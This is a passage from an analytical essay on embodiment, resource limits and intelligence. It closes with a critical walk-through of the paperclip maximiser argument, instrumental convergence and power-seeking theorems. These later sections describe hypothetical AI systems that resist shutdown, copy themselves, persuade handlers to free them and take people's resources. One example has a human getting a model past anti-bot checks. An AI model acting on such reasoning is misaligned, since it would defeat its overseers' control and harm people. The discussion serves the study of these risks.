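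Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that the information is there. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, they trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of about 2,400 words, then checked how closely its judgments of which words are alike matched people's. On an evaluation set of 1,572 English words, the match rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training the model on Dutch ratings instead raised the match on English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's match on movement also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35.

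The few thousand ratings must have taught the model how to use something it had already learned, since they were too few to have taught it about so many other words in another language. Wu and colleagues got little improvement when they trained the model on questions and answers, so the form of the training mattered. The ratings came from people with bodies, so the model learned about their experience second-hand.

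When Xu and colleagues first asked the models how much they experienced a thing by touch or movement, the models answered that they had no body, so the researchers had to ask how much "human beings" experience it. Someone who has never been able to smell can still answer how much human beings experience a rose by smell. A high score on any of these tests therefore shows that a model has information about human experience, but not that it has a concept in Barsalou's sense, built from its own experience.

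A body may also make concepts easier to learn. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3, whereas a child learns what a flower is from a few flowers and some conversation. The difference is in how much input learning takes, which may not matter to a company that can afford the text.

### A thinker with no senses

Language models at least receive text, but Chalmers considers a more extreme case, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything, including its own body, and has no mental images either. He calls this being a pure thinker. He takes the idea partly from the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully formed and floating in air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that he couldn't feel them touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure that he existed.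 The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he has senses but isn't using them.

Chalmers argues in three steps that a pure thinker is possible. First, we can imagine an AI system with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Second, if we can imagine something without contradiction, we should accept that it is possible unless we find a reason to think otherwise. Third, none of the likely reasons establishes enough to rule out a pure thinker.

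Chalmers argues that the best evidence ties only some human concepts to the senses. He is responding to the possibility that all thinking might be found to involve the senses, as all water was found to be H₂O. The evidence is similarly limited for theories that thought depends on the body, on movement or on the thinker's surroundings. The argument he made with Clark about Otto's notebook showed at most that some thinking extends beyond the head. He notes that even Barsalou allows that an AI system might have concepts with no sensory content.

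The second step is the weakest. Before people knew any chemistry, they could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, though such water is impossible. Chalmers's rule allows for such discoveries, so the argument can only put the burden of proof on his opponents. He calls his case "far from conclusive". The burden seems fair for arithmetic, since nobody has explained what a sense of touch would contribute to a proof about primes.

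The argument is also only about whether a pure thinker could have thoughts, and doesn't explain how it would acquire them. Chalmers thinks that a human born with no working senses would very probably never learn to think. A pure thinker would have to start with its concepts in place or get them from whoever built it, so the idea is little help to an engineer who wants a machine to learn what the world is like.

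Chalmers concedes that such a thinker couldn't fully grasp sensory concepts such as "red", "painful" and "loud", or practical ones such as "walking" and "dancing", or understand how to ride a bicycle. It could think about space as a mathematical structure, but perhaps not as we see it. Since nothing outside would affect it, it arguably couldn't think about water or Barack Obama in particular, only about whatever fits a certain description. It would be left with logic, mathematics, causes, its own mind and speculation about what lies beyond it.

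A pure thinker that could also read and write would escape some of these limits. It could learn the name "Obama" from people who had learned it from others, in a chain that leads back to the man. Most of us can think about Julius Caesar in this way. Chalmers concludes that the lack of other senses doesn't prevent language models from thinking or from referring to things in the world, though he doesn't claim that they do think. The limits on "red" and on riding a bicycle would remain. The model would be like a colour scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows everything about red except what it is like to see it.

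Several of Chalmers's opponents think the limits are much more fundamental. The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy hold that word meaning must be grounded in perception and action, in machines as well as people. The philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that a language model has no stable body or lasting world to be aware of, so its knowledge is limited to words and its common sense is "skin deep". The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compare such a model to a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people and learns to predict their messages. They say the octopus will never understand what the messages mean, however well it predicts them.

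These critics make two different complaints. One is that a model's words aren't connected to anything. Chalmers's chain of speakers seems to supply that connection, and it would also connect the octopus to the things the messages are about.

The other complaint is that the knowledge is shallow, which can be tested. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. If shallow knowledge means failing at unfamiliar problems, language models' results in mathematics and programming are evidence against the complaint in those fields. The complaint is more accurate about how language models control robots, and perhaps about how they rate movement.

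Chalmers also asks whether senses improve thinking about other subjects. OpenAI gave the same standardised exams to a text-only version of GPT-4 and a version that also accepted images, and their scores were usually equal or very close. Chalmers expects the same result whenever two powerful models receive the same information, one as pictures and the other as descriptions. The format matters for a person because seeing a diagram and reading a description of it are very different processes, but they are much more alike for a language model, which receives both as strings of numbers.

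### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) take a position between Chalmers and his opponents. They agree with his opponents that intelligence requires grounding, which they define as giving symbols consistent meanings that depend on something outside the symbols. But they argue that an agent can get grounding from a digital environment, without embodiment, which they define as presence in physical space.

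They define intelligence by four abilities and ask what each requires:

- Motivation means preferring some states of the world to others. Symbols alone don't make one state better than another, so the preference has to come from what the symbols stand for.
- Prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text from statistics.
- Understanding causes requires acting and observing the results, in an environment with consistent rules.
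- Learning from experience requires telling better results from worse ones, and so needs grounding for the same reason as motivation.

None of the four mentions a body, so Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence doesn't require one. Their example is a tool-using language model asked to earn a certain amount of money. It looks for programming work to sell. A cooperative human transfers money and gets the model past the checks that keep bots off websites, but has to leave all the ideas to the model.

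The argument that intelligence doesn't require a body is valid but partly circular. The conclusion follows if the four abilities are enough for intelligence and an agent can have all four without a body, but the definitions settle much of this in advance. Ma and Narayanan identify an agent with its internal logic, so the computer it runs on can't count as its body. They also classify emotion, consciousness and the ability to form new goals as human qualities instead of parts of intelligence. Anyone who thinks intelligence includes these will deny that the four abilities are enough.

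In their defence, they drew the list from five published definitions, including Legg and Hutter's, rather than inventing it to suit themselves. They also give a substantial reply to theories that trace intelligence to the struggle to stay alive. They argue that survival is just a very hard, long-term goal in a changing world, and that a hard enough goal in a rich enough digital environment could demand as much intelligence.

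Ma and Narayanan apply the definitions unevenly, however. Legg and Hutter require success in a wide range of environments, and a kitchen is an environment. But when Ma and Narayanan respond to the objection that a digital agent would lack physical intuition, they define intelligence as mastery of the agent's own environment, so an agent that never enters a kitchen doesn't need physical intuition. By that standard, a program that only plays chess could be intelligent too. To keep Legg and Hutter's wider standard, they would have to show that the agent could learn about kitchens without entering one. They do argue that it could learn from video with enough computing power, but they concede that having a body may be the only practical way to learn.

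The case for grounding has a different weakness. Four abilities that are enough for intelligence may not all be necessary for it. Driving is enough to get someone to work, and driving requires fuel, but she could get there without fuel by walking. Ma and Narayanan try to address this by saying that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, but they would also need to show that every other route to intelligence requires grounding.

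Ma and Narayanan's examples make it unclear what counts as grounding. They cite programs that mastered chess and Go through self-play as proof that an agent without a body can learn from experience. The pieces in these programs don't stand for anything outside the game. If the rules and the final score are enough to ground them, then any program with a score is grounded, and the grounding requirement excludes almost nothing. If they aren't enough, these programs have goals and learn from experience without grounding, which Ma and Narayanan say is impossible.

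Their distinction is still useful because a coding agent, unlike a woman alone with a Chinese dictionary, is in contact with something that can prove it wrong. That contact can ground words such as "file" and "error" without a body, but not "heavy", which the agent still has to learn from people who have lifted things.

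## How limits of time, energy and memory shape thought

People have to learn words like "heavy" from a small amount of experience. They also think slowly, forget most of what they read and make predictable mistakes. On the pure intelligence view, these are defects that a machine could do without. Mitchell suspects that such qualities may be what makes people "generally intelligent social beings rather than narrow savants". Her suspicion is easiest to examine for limits on time and computing power, because researchers can work out how a mind with a given amount of each ought to think.

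### Three human limits

Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that people face every problem with limited time, a single brain with fixed computing power, and no way to copy its contents into another. He derives much of what seems distinctive about human thought from these three limits.

People have limited time, so they have to learn from little data. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger wouldn't survive long enough to see them. Even a long life provides less than a million hours of experience, a small fraction of the time a person would need to read GPT-3's training text. People therefore have to rely on inductive bias, which is anything apart from the data that influences what a learner concludes. A gazelle that runs shortly after birth depends on it heavily.

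Griffiths suggests that evolution gave people their inductive biases through a process similar to metalearning, or learning to learn. In one common metalearning method, an inner loop trains a neural network briefly on each of many tasks, and an outer loop adjusts the network's starting weights so that this brief training works better. The outer loop corresponds to evolution and the inner loop to learning during a person's life. Engineers mainly use the method when data for each new task is scarce, because collecting more data, when they can, is often easier and more successful.

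The length of a life also affects how long exploring is worthwhile. A woman who has just moved to a town benefits from trying new cafés, because she can go back to the best one for years. On her last day there, she is better off going to her favourite. Griffiths cites the proposal that this explains why children explore so much.

Limited computing power leads people to break problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of a Rubik's cube memorise standard sequences of moves and aim for subgoals such as completing one side. They take around 50 moves, though a computer analysis showed that no position needs more than 20. Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as a gigantic lookup table without much structure, while the human method fits in a short booklet. He concludes that subgoals aren't necessary for intelligence, since a system with enough computing power could plan the whole solution.

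That is true in principle, but few machines are in that situation. The Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion positions, too many for an ordinary computer to store. A widely used solving program by Herbert Kociemba uses a subgoal, first bringing the cube into a simpler set of positions and then solving it from there. Language models also do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps. They may have learned to do this from human writing, but it helps them for a separate reason. A typical model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) and can do more only by producing more tokens.

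The limit on communication explains teaching, writing and language, all of which help people pass on what they can't copy. Griffiths expects that machines able to copy data directly might do without them. He thinks such machines would still be intelligent, but with a different "flavor" of intelligence. The machines he expects to resemble us are those with the same limits, such as a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth. His account gives Mitchell less support than it seems to, because explaining human traits by human limits implies that an intelligent machine with other limits could lack those traits.

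### When a bias is worth having

Dresp-Langley (2021) notes in *On Information Processing Limitations In Humans and Machines* that people take longer to respond as the information they must handle becomes more complex. A choice between two equally likely buttons involves one bit of information, while a choice among eight involves three and so takes longer.

Resource rationality is the idea that a sensible agent takes such costs into account. The usual theory of rational choice tells an agent to pick the action with the best expected result. The resource-rational rule applies one level up, and tells it to pick the way of thinking with the highest expected benefit minus cost. Griffiths writes this as choosing the computation c that maximises

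$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_{p_c(x\mid a)}[u(x)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

Here a is an action, x is an outcome, u(x) is how good that outcome is, and p<sub>c</sub> is the agent's estimate of the probabilities after doing the computation.

Suppose a woman is deciding how much to offer for a used car. She starts from the seller's asking price, which is too high, and each step of thought brings her estimate closer to what the car is worth. Her decision is worth 60 points on average after one step, 70 after two, 74 after three and 76 after four.

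| Steps of thought | Benefit | Benefit minus cost, at 5 points a step | Benefit minus cost, at 1 point a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 55 | 59 |
| 2 | 70 | **60** | 68 |
| 3 | 74 | 59 | 71 |
| 4 | 76 | 56 | **72** |

If each step loses her 5 points, she should stop after two, because a third would gain her only 4. Her estimate will still be too close to the asking price, a bias psychologists call anchoring. A psychologist who looked only at her estimates would think her irrational, but she would do worse if she thought for longer. If each step loses her only 1 point, she should take all four, and stopping after two out of habit would leave her 4 points worse off. So a bias can be justified when further thought would lose more points than it gains, but stop being justified when each step loses fewer.

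The example also shows that the limit itself doesn't help her. Her best result is 60 when thinking uses a lot of resources and 72 when it uses few. This holds generally, because an agent that comes to need fewer resources for thinking can always think as before and use less. Resource rationality explains why a limited mind would have certain biases, but it gives no reason to build the limit or the biases into a machine that needs few resources to think.

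This kind of explanation is easy to overuse, because a researcher can make almost any mistake look sensible by assuming that avoiding it would have taken too much time, energy or memory. The explanation is convincing only if she measures what avoiding the mistake would have taken separately, for instance in seconds. The agent also has to decide how long to think, and that decision itself takes thought. People presumably make it mostly by habit, and a habit may persist after the limits that justified it have changed.

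### Networks that pay for long connections

A limit might still be useful if it changed what a system learned. In 2023, Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues tested one physical limit on an artificial neural network. They gave each node a position in a virtual space and made distant nodes harder to connect, since long connections in a brain take a lot of resources to grow and maintain. According to the University of Cambridge, the network then had to learn a simplified maze task, in which it combined several pieces of information to find the shortest route.

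The trained networks resembled brains in several ways. They developed hubs, which are nodes with many connections that pass information across the network. They formed clusters of closely connected nodes, with enough links between clusters for a signal to get anywhere in a few steps. A single node might also represent both the goal and the next move, responding to different features of the maze at different moments, as neurons in complex animals do. The researchers hadn't designed any of these properties, so the result is good evidence that a shortage of space and energy helps explain why brains have them.

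It is much weaker evidence that the shortage makes anyone more intelligent. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) describes such networks as "preserving strong task performance", which means that they still performed well under the limit, not that they needed it. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* addresses a separate question, whether the brain's layout improves learning. It reports that the layout gave networks a learning advantage, but that training partly undid that layout as the networks learned their task. This suggests that a constraint can help early in learning and hinder it later.

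Achterberg himself limits the conclusion to systems that face problems like ours. He expects robot controllers to look more like brains, because a robot has to process new information constantly on limited electricity. He doesn't expect this of systems that run on large computing clusters and do very different work.

### Making do with too little

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its surroundings with less knowledge, time and computing power than its problems would ideally require.

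A nurse in an emergency department works under the conditions Wang requires for intelligence. She is finite, because she can examine only so many people in an hour. She works in real time, because patients arrive while she is busy and a correct diagnosis may be useless if it comes too late. Her work is open, because the next patient may have an illness she has never seen. No procedure guarantees the best decision, so she has to use her experience and time as well as she can. A program that sorts a list doesn't work under these conditions, so Wang doesn't count it as intelligent, however fast it is.

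AIXI, which gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, doesn't qualify either, because although it starts with little knowledge of its environment, it has unlimited computation. Like Wang's definition, newer ones often include limits on resources. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), for example, calls intelligence a "resource-bounded capacity" and treats it as inseparable from finite energy, time and memory.

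Wang uses "adaptation" to mean the attempt, not the result. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) explains that a system that is intelligent in this sense makes the fullest use of what it has but may still fail. This is fair to someone unlucky, since experience helps only if the future resembles the past. But we would hesitate to call a nurse intelligent if she constantly adjusted her methods and her patients never did any better. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, sensibly suggests that success should count for slightly more, as it does when we judge animals and human experts.

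Wang's definition requires a mind to have limits, but they needn't be human ones. Whether resources are insufficient depends on the task, so a computer a million times faster than a brain would still qualify if its tasks were hard enough. Wang is sceptical about superintelligence for another reason. He argues that if intelligence consists of certain principles, a machine that follows them may solve some problems better than we do but will remain comprehensible, because we already understand the principles. This seems too optimistic, since the programmers of a chess engine understand the principles of its search but still can't predict its moves or beat it.

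### Can a thinking computer add fast?

Hofstadter doubted that a thinking computer could add fast, because people think at what he calls the symbol level, which has no access to their neurons' calculations. He considers this lucky, since such access would make them "addle-brained". Mitchell extends the point to self-improvement in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*. She argues that a machine's "intelligence" level probably won't have seamless access to its "software" level, just as people can't easily re-engineer their own brains.

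The chips that run language models do exact arithmetic trillions of times a second, but a model has to learn addition from its training, like any other skill. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total, and another found its last digit, with the help of a feature that becomes active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and that favours an answer ending in 5. Together these gave 95. According to a review of the paper, the same feature was active when the model calculated the year of a citation or filled in a spreadsheet.

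Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) also reports that when the model was asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had learned to do addition separately.

Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by a kind of rotation, much as we add five hours to nine o'clock by moving the hand round to two. This is also a method the network learned, not the chip's own adding circuit.

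So Hofstadter was right about language models without tools. They can't use their hardware's fast arithmetic, and in the case that Anthropic studied, the model's account of its own method was wrong. But a model with tools can write a line of code, run it on an ordinary processor and read the exact answer. It can add a million numbers in a file this way in well under a second of computing time. The work doesn't muddle the model, because it receives only the total and not the million steps.

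Mitchell could reply that people use calculators too, and she points out that computers have made people collectively more intelligent. Using a calculator isn't the same as having seamless access to exact arithmetic. That difference matters for a claim about how minds work internally, but much less for a forecast of what machines will do. A system that can reason about a budget and then have a program calculate it exactly has the mix of generality and precision that she thought unlikely, even if the arithmetic happens outside the network.

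Her point about self-improvement is stronger. A model with the right permissions could copy or overwrite the file that contains its weights, which nobody can do with a brain. It still couldn't identify which weights to change, because even the developers, as Anthropic admits, don't understand how models do most of what they do. But developers improve models without this understanding, by changing the training and testing the result. A model that could write and run training programs could use the same method on a successor.

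### Brains and computers in the same units

A resting adult uses about 100 watts, of which the brain uses about a fifth, or 20 watts. Nvidia's H100, a chip that became common in AI data centres in 2023, draws up to 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. The gap can shrink or reverse when we compare the energy used per task. If a woman takes half an hour to write a page, her brain uses 36,000 joules in that time. A 10-kilowatt server that took ten seconds to write the page would use 100,000 joules. But if it wrote pages for fifty people at once in that time, it would use only 2,000 joules per page.

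The brain's energy advantage over machines is greatest in learning. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, more than 350 times as much, and developers have since trained much larger models. But a company can train a model once and make any number of copies, whereas every child has to learn from the start.

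How much faster a computer is than a brain depends heavily on what we measure. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip goes through more than a billion cycles a second, so the parts of a computer are millions of times faster. But a language model that writes 50 words a second is only 20 times faster than someone speaking at 150 words a minute. The brain makes up much of the difference because its tens of billions of neurons work at once, while a large model has to do an enormous number of calculations for every word.

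The gap is wider for working memory. People can keep roughly four unrelated items in mind, while some current models accept a million tokens of text, the length of several long novels. The text is perhaps more like a book open on a desk than thoughts held in mind, and models tend to overlook details in very long inputs. Even so, a model can repeat a list of a thousand random words after one reading, which no ordinary person can do.

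The greatest difference is that a model can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The copy would have all the original's skills and flaws, so a thousand copies checking each other's work might all miss the same mistake.

Griffiths's suggestion that machines could also pool their experience holds during training, because the computers combine the corrections from many examples at each step. But once copies of a model are working on separate jobs, what each one finds out stays in its own input. Agents that share a project therefore usually send each other written messages, as people do, so they still need language.

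### Does a machine need sleep?

Mitchell lists sleep among the things the imagined superintelligence would do without. In one sense machines already do without it, since a server that has run for a week answers as well as it did on the first day. Models often get worse during a very long conversation, as their input fills up with old material, but a user can fix this at once by starting a new one.

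One function of sleep is to strengthen memories, though biologists still disagree about what else it does. When a rat sleeps after running through a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming memories, repeat patterns of activity from the run. The program that DeepMind trained to play Atari video games in the 2010s did something similar. It stored its past moves and learned from random samples of them, mixing old experience with new. Without such mixing, a network that learns a new task tends to lose what it learned before.

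Many learning systems, with or without a body, may therefore need to go back over experience. Some can do this without stopping their other work. The Atari program replayed old moves while it went on playing, and a company can train one copy of a model while another answers questions. An animal has only one brain, but dolphins, which have to keep coming up for air, come closest to doing both at once by sleeping with half of the brain at a time.

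## How the paperclip maximiser argument works

A machine that never sleeps is useful only if it is working toward something people want. The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI that works without rest toward something almost worthless. It is the best-known thought experiment to come out of the pure intelligence picture. Bostrom and others arrived at it by asking what a very intelligent agent might do if it had a goal but no human needs, moods or attachments.

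### Where the paperclips came from

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have human motives. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Such a machine might serve humanity without any wish to rebel, or it might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resist every attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper he describes how well-meaning programmers could make a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, so that it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

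The paperclip company, which neither passage mentions, appears in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where an AI that manages a factory has the final goal of maximising paperclip production. A final goal is one that an agent pursues as an end in itself. Popular retellings usually follow this version, in which somebody asks for paperclips and the machine takes the request too far.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells the story differently. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry on an online forum, he first mentioned the machine on Extropians, a mailing list for futurists. It isn't certain who thought of the machine. An earlier wording in the edit history of the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* credits conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003.

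In Yudkowsky's version, the designers want the AI to have some useful goal and never ask for paperclips, but the process that forms its goals gives it one that looks arbitrary to any human. For example, developers might reward a model for helpful answers, and it might come to value some pattern that happened to appear in most of the answers they rewarded. If it became powerful enough, it would fill the universe with whatever had this pattern and took the fewest resources to make, which could be a molecular squiggle shaped roughly like a paperclip. LessWrong now calls the machine a "squiggle maximizer" to prevent confusion with the version about a factory.

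Researchers call it an outer alignment failure when designers specify the wrong goal, and an inner alignment failure when they specify a good goal but training produces a different one. Yudkowsky said many years later that he originally meant the paperclip maximiser to illustrate an inner failure, though the term "inner alignment" dates only from 2019. The distinction matters whatever he had in mind at the time. If the danger came only from a foolish instruction, designers could avoid it by giving a sensible one, but in Yudkowsky's version that isn't enough.

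His later work keeps this idea without the paperclips. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses a fictional AI called Sable that is working on mathematics problems. Training has given Sable useful habits, such as probing the boundaries of every problem and never wasting a scarce resource. These habits give rise to strange preferences that nobody intended. This example is closer than the factory story to how developers build AI today, since they adjust a network's weights through training rather than writing its goals in code. But because the example is fictional, it doesn't show how often training would go wrong in this way.

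### What the thought experiment is for

According to LessWrong, paperclips made a good example because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser, and because paperclips seem harmless and arouse little emotion. If the AI's goal were to win a war, a reader might blame the war for the harm. The argument also works with noble goals. An AI whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could achieve it by killing everyone who might get cancer, and one whose goal was to prove a theorem might turn all the matter it could reach into computers.

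The story therefore illustrates how a highly intelligent agent might value nothing that people value, and might destroy people without malice. It isn't a forecast that a stationery company will build the first AGI, or a claim that machines carry out orders mechanically. Nor does it establish that the universe would end up containing only identical paperclips. Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, suggests that making paperclips on such a scale could produce exploration, conflict, evolution and perhaps culture as side effects, though he agrees that it would be a catastrophe for humanity.

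### The steps of the argument

The argument behind the story needs four premises. The agent has a final goal with no upper limit. Its intelligence doesn't prevent that goal from being worthless. The goal gives it reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from interfering. And it is capable enough to succeed. If all four are true, people lose what they need to live, even though the agent has nothing against them.

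In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the goal exactly. The agent always prefers the action it expects to lead to more paperclips, counting each paperclip for every second it lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. One more paperclip is worth as much as the first, however many already exist. Hardly anyone values anything this way. A hungry woman, for example, wants a second sandwich less than the first and doesn't want a tenth at all.

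Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call goals like this open-ended. "Maximize pleasure" is open-ended because it has no limit in time or space, while "have fun tonight" covers only one night. They think developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

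Yudkowsky adds that the agent needn't be as single-minded as the one in the story. An AI might acquire a hundred different goals from training, and if it could always achieve just one of them a little better by using more energy, it would have a reason to take all the energy it could. This makes the premise more plausible, since a random mixture of goals seems more likely than the single goal of making paperclips. But his only support for the claim that one of the hundred would be open-ended is that such goals are simpler than limited ones, which he doesn't demonstrate. Companies want systems that work hard, but most jobs come to an end. An accountant can be extremely thorough about a tax return and still stop once she has filed it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* also suggests that developers could satisfy some unintended preferences, such as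 a preference for high scores, using few resources.

The second premise rests on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence", Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Chess programs make the thesis plausible. They search for moves that lead to the positions they score highest. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search will make the program as good at losing as it was at winning. "More or less" allows for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple agent to represent.

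Some critics reject the orthogonality thesis because they believe that a truly intelligent system would know better than to pursue such a goal. Even if they are wrong, the thesis implies only that a worthless goal is possible, not that it is likely. LessWrong fills this gap with a separate claim, that human values are unlikely to emerge by themselves from a generic process of optimisation. But training a model on human writing isn't generic in this sense. It might make humanlike goals much more probable than squiggles, or it might teach the model to describe humanlike goals without acquiring them, and the orthogonality thesis is compatible with either outcome.

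### Why different goals might need the same means

Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the third premise in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argues that a chess-playing robot will resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and make copies of itself unless its designers take special precautions. It can't win games while it is off, and more computing power would help it win more of them. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence. He lists five things that would help with a very wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

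"Drive" is a misleading word for these, because it suggests something like hunger. A person pulls her hand out of a fire without working out that an injury would interfere with her plans. The paperclip maximiser has no such reflex. It protects itself only if it expects fewer paperclips to exist without it, and it would melt itself down if that produced more. It also has to get this calculation right. AIXI can't represent the possibility that a falling anvil would end its ability to make choices, so it could be brilliant at making paperclips and still fail to protect itself properly. The argument therefore assumes an embedded agent, one that understands that it is a physical object and knows what could break it.

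In the argument, the machine treats people as obstacles and as raw material. Yudkowsky's best-known line is that we are "made of atoms it can use for something else". *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that the biosphere contains a lot of energy. The online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argue that the machine would have little reason to keep us alive as workers, because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

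The last premise is that the machine could achieve its goal. Bostrom thought in 2003 that the first superintelligence might have no rival, because it would plan better than people and could develop powerful new technologies. He also thought it might persuade its handlers to release it from an isolated computer. His evidence was Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment, in which a person played the AI. The experiment is some evidence that people can be persuaded, but very little evidence of what a machine could do once it was free.

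### A hundred units of metal

An example shows how the premises work together. Suppose the world contains 100 units of metal. Ten belong to a paperclip maximiser, and the other 90 are in people's bridges, ambulances and saucepans. Plan A uses only the machine's own metal and almost always works. Plan B takes all 100 units, but people might stop it, and then the machine makes no clips.

| Plan | Metal used | Clips if it works | Chance that it works | Expected clips |
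|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 990 |
| B | 100 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 |

The expected number of clips is the number the plan makes if it works, multiplied by the chance that it works. A cautious person might choose Plan A because it is nearly certain to produce something. The maximiser chooses Plan B, because 5,000 is more than 990. If p is the chance that Plan B works, the machine prefers it whenever

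$$10{,}000\,p > 990$$

which means whenever p is above 0.099. Even a plan that failed nine times out of ten would be better than Plan A, by ten clips.

If the machine were weaker and had only a 5% chance of taking the metal, Plan B would be worth 500 clips, so the machine would choose Plan A. It would make its thousand clips and leave everybody else's metal alone. Anyone watching might conclude that its goal was modest, even though it was the same as the dangerous machine's. So the argument needs the premise about capability, and a weak system's good behaviour is poor evidence of what a stronger one with the same goal would do.

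The maximiser is dangerous because its goal has no limit but its resources do. It has no bodily needs, so it never gets hungry or tired and turns to something else. Its objective contains no restrictions, so melting an ambulance doesn't count against a plan. Both plans produce 100 clips from each unit of metal, so the only advantage of Plan B is that it uses more metal. If the machine owned more metal than it could ever use, it would gain nothing from the ambulances and would be taking a risk for no reason. In practice it would then run short of something else, such as energy, because no physical machine has unlimited resources.

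A restriction would change the result. Suppose the designers subtract 50 clips from the machine's score for every unit of metal it tries to take from people. Plan B now loses 4,500 and is worth 500, so the machine chooses Plan A. (Capping the score at 1,000 clips would have the same effect, since Plan B would again be worth 500.) But if the machine improves until Plan B works 60% of the time, the plan is worth 6,000 minus 4,500, or 1,500, and the penalty is no longer enough. A penalty of 101 clips per unit would be enough even if Plan B were certain to work. Choosing this number is easy when metal is the only thing at stake, but a real designer would have to set a penalty for everything people care about.

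The machine might also bargain by leaving people ten units of metal. It could then make at most 9,000 clips, so at even odds the plan would be worth 4,500, which is worse than Plan B. But if people then resisted less and its chance of success rose to 0.6, the plan would be worth 5,400, and the machine would do better to leave them the metal. It would no longer have this reason to bargain once it could easily take everything, because 10,000 certain clips are better than 9,000.

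Yudkowsky makes the same point about sunlight. He argues, against people who expect otherwise, that a superintelligence wouldn't leave the Earth alone merely because the solar system has plenty of resources elsewhere. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that collected the rest would give up very little by letting us keep it. The proportion is about the same as $77 out of the $170 billion held by the businessman Bernard Arnault, who doesn't give people $77 merely because he can afford it.

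The comparison is a good answer to anyone who relies only on the size of the solar system. It also shows how much the argument depends on the machine's complete indifference. A pure paperclip maximiser gives human life no value, but a machine with a hundred goals that cared even slightly about our survival might give up half a billionth of its resources to keep us alive. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to care about us even that much. This is a claim about what training produces, and the paperclip story provides no evidence for it.

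### Do most goals favour power?

Alexander Turner and colleagues stated part of instrumental convergence mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They considered an agent in a world with a finite number of states and asked how many possible goals would make a given action the best one.

Suppose an agent can switch itself off, or stay on and then settle permanently in one of three rooms. That gives four possible endings, and a goal ranks them from best to worst. Of the 24 possible rankings, six put being off first and 18 put one of the rooms first. So staying on is the right choice for three quarters of the goals, and with 99 rooms it would be right for 99% of them. Staying on is usually right because most of the endings require it, even though survival isn't part of any of the goals.

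The theorems require a symmetry of this kind. Roughly, one choice must offer a copy of everything the other offers, plus something more. The agent must also know how its world works and choose perfectly. In the version about final outcomes, it must care about the distant future as much as the present. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise an earlier version of the result as saying that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. Their summary leaves out the symmetry, without which the claim may be false.

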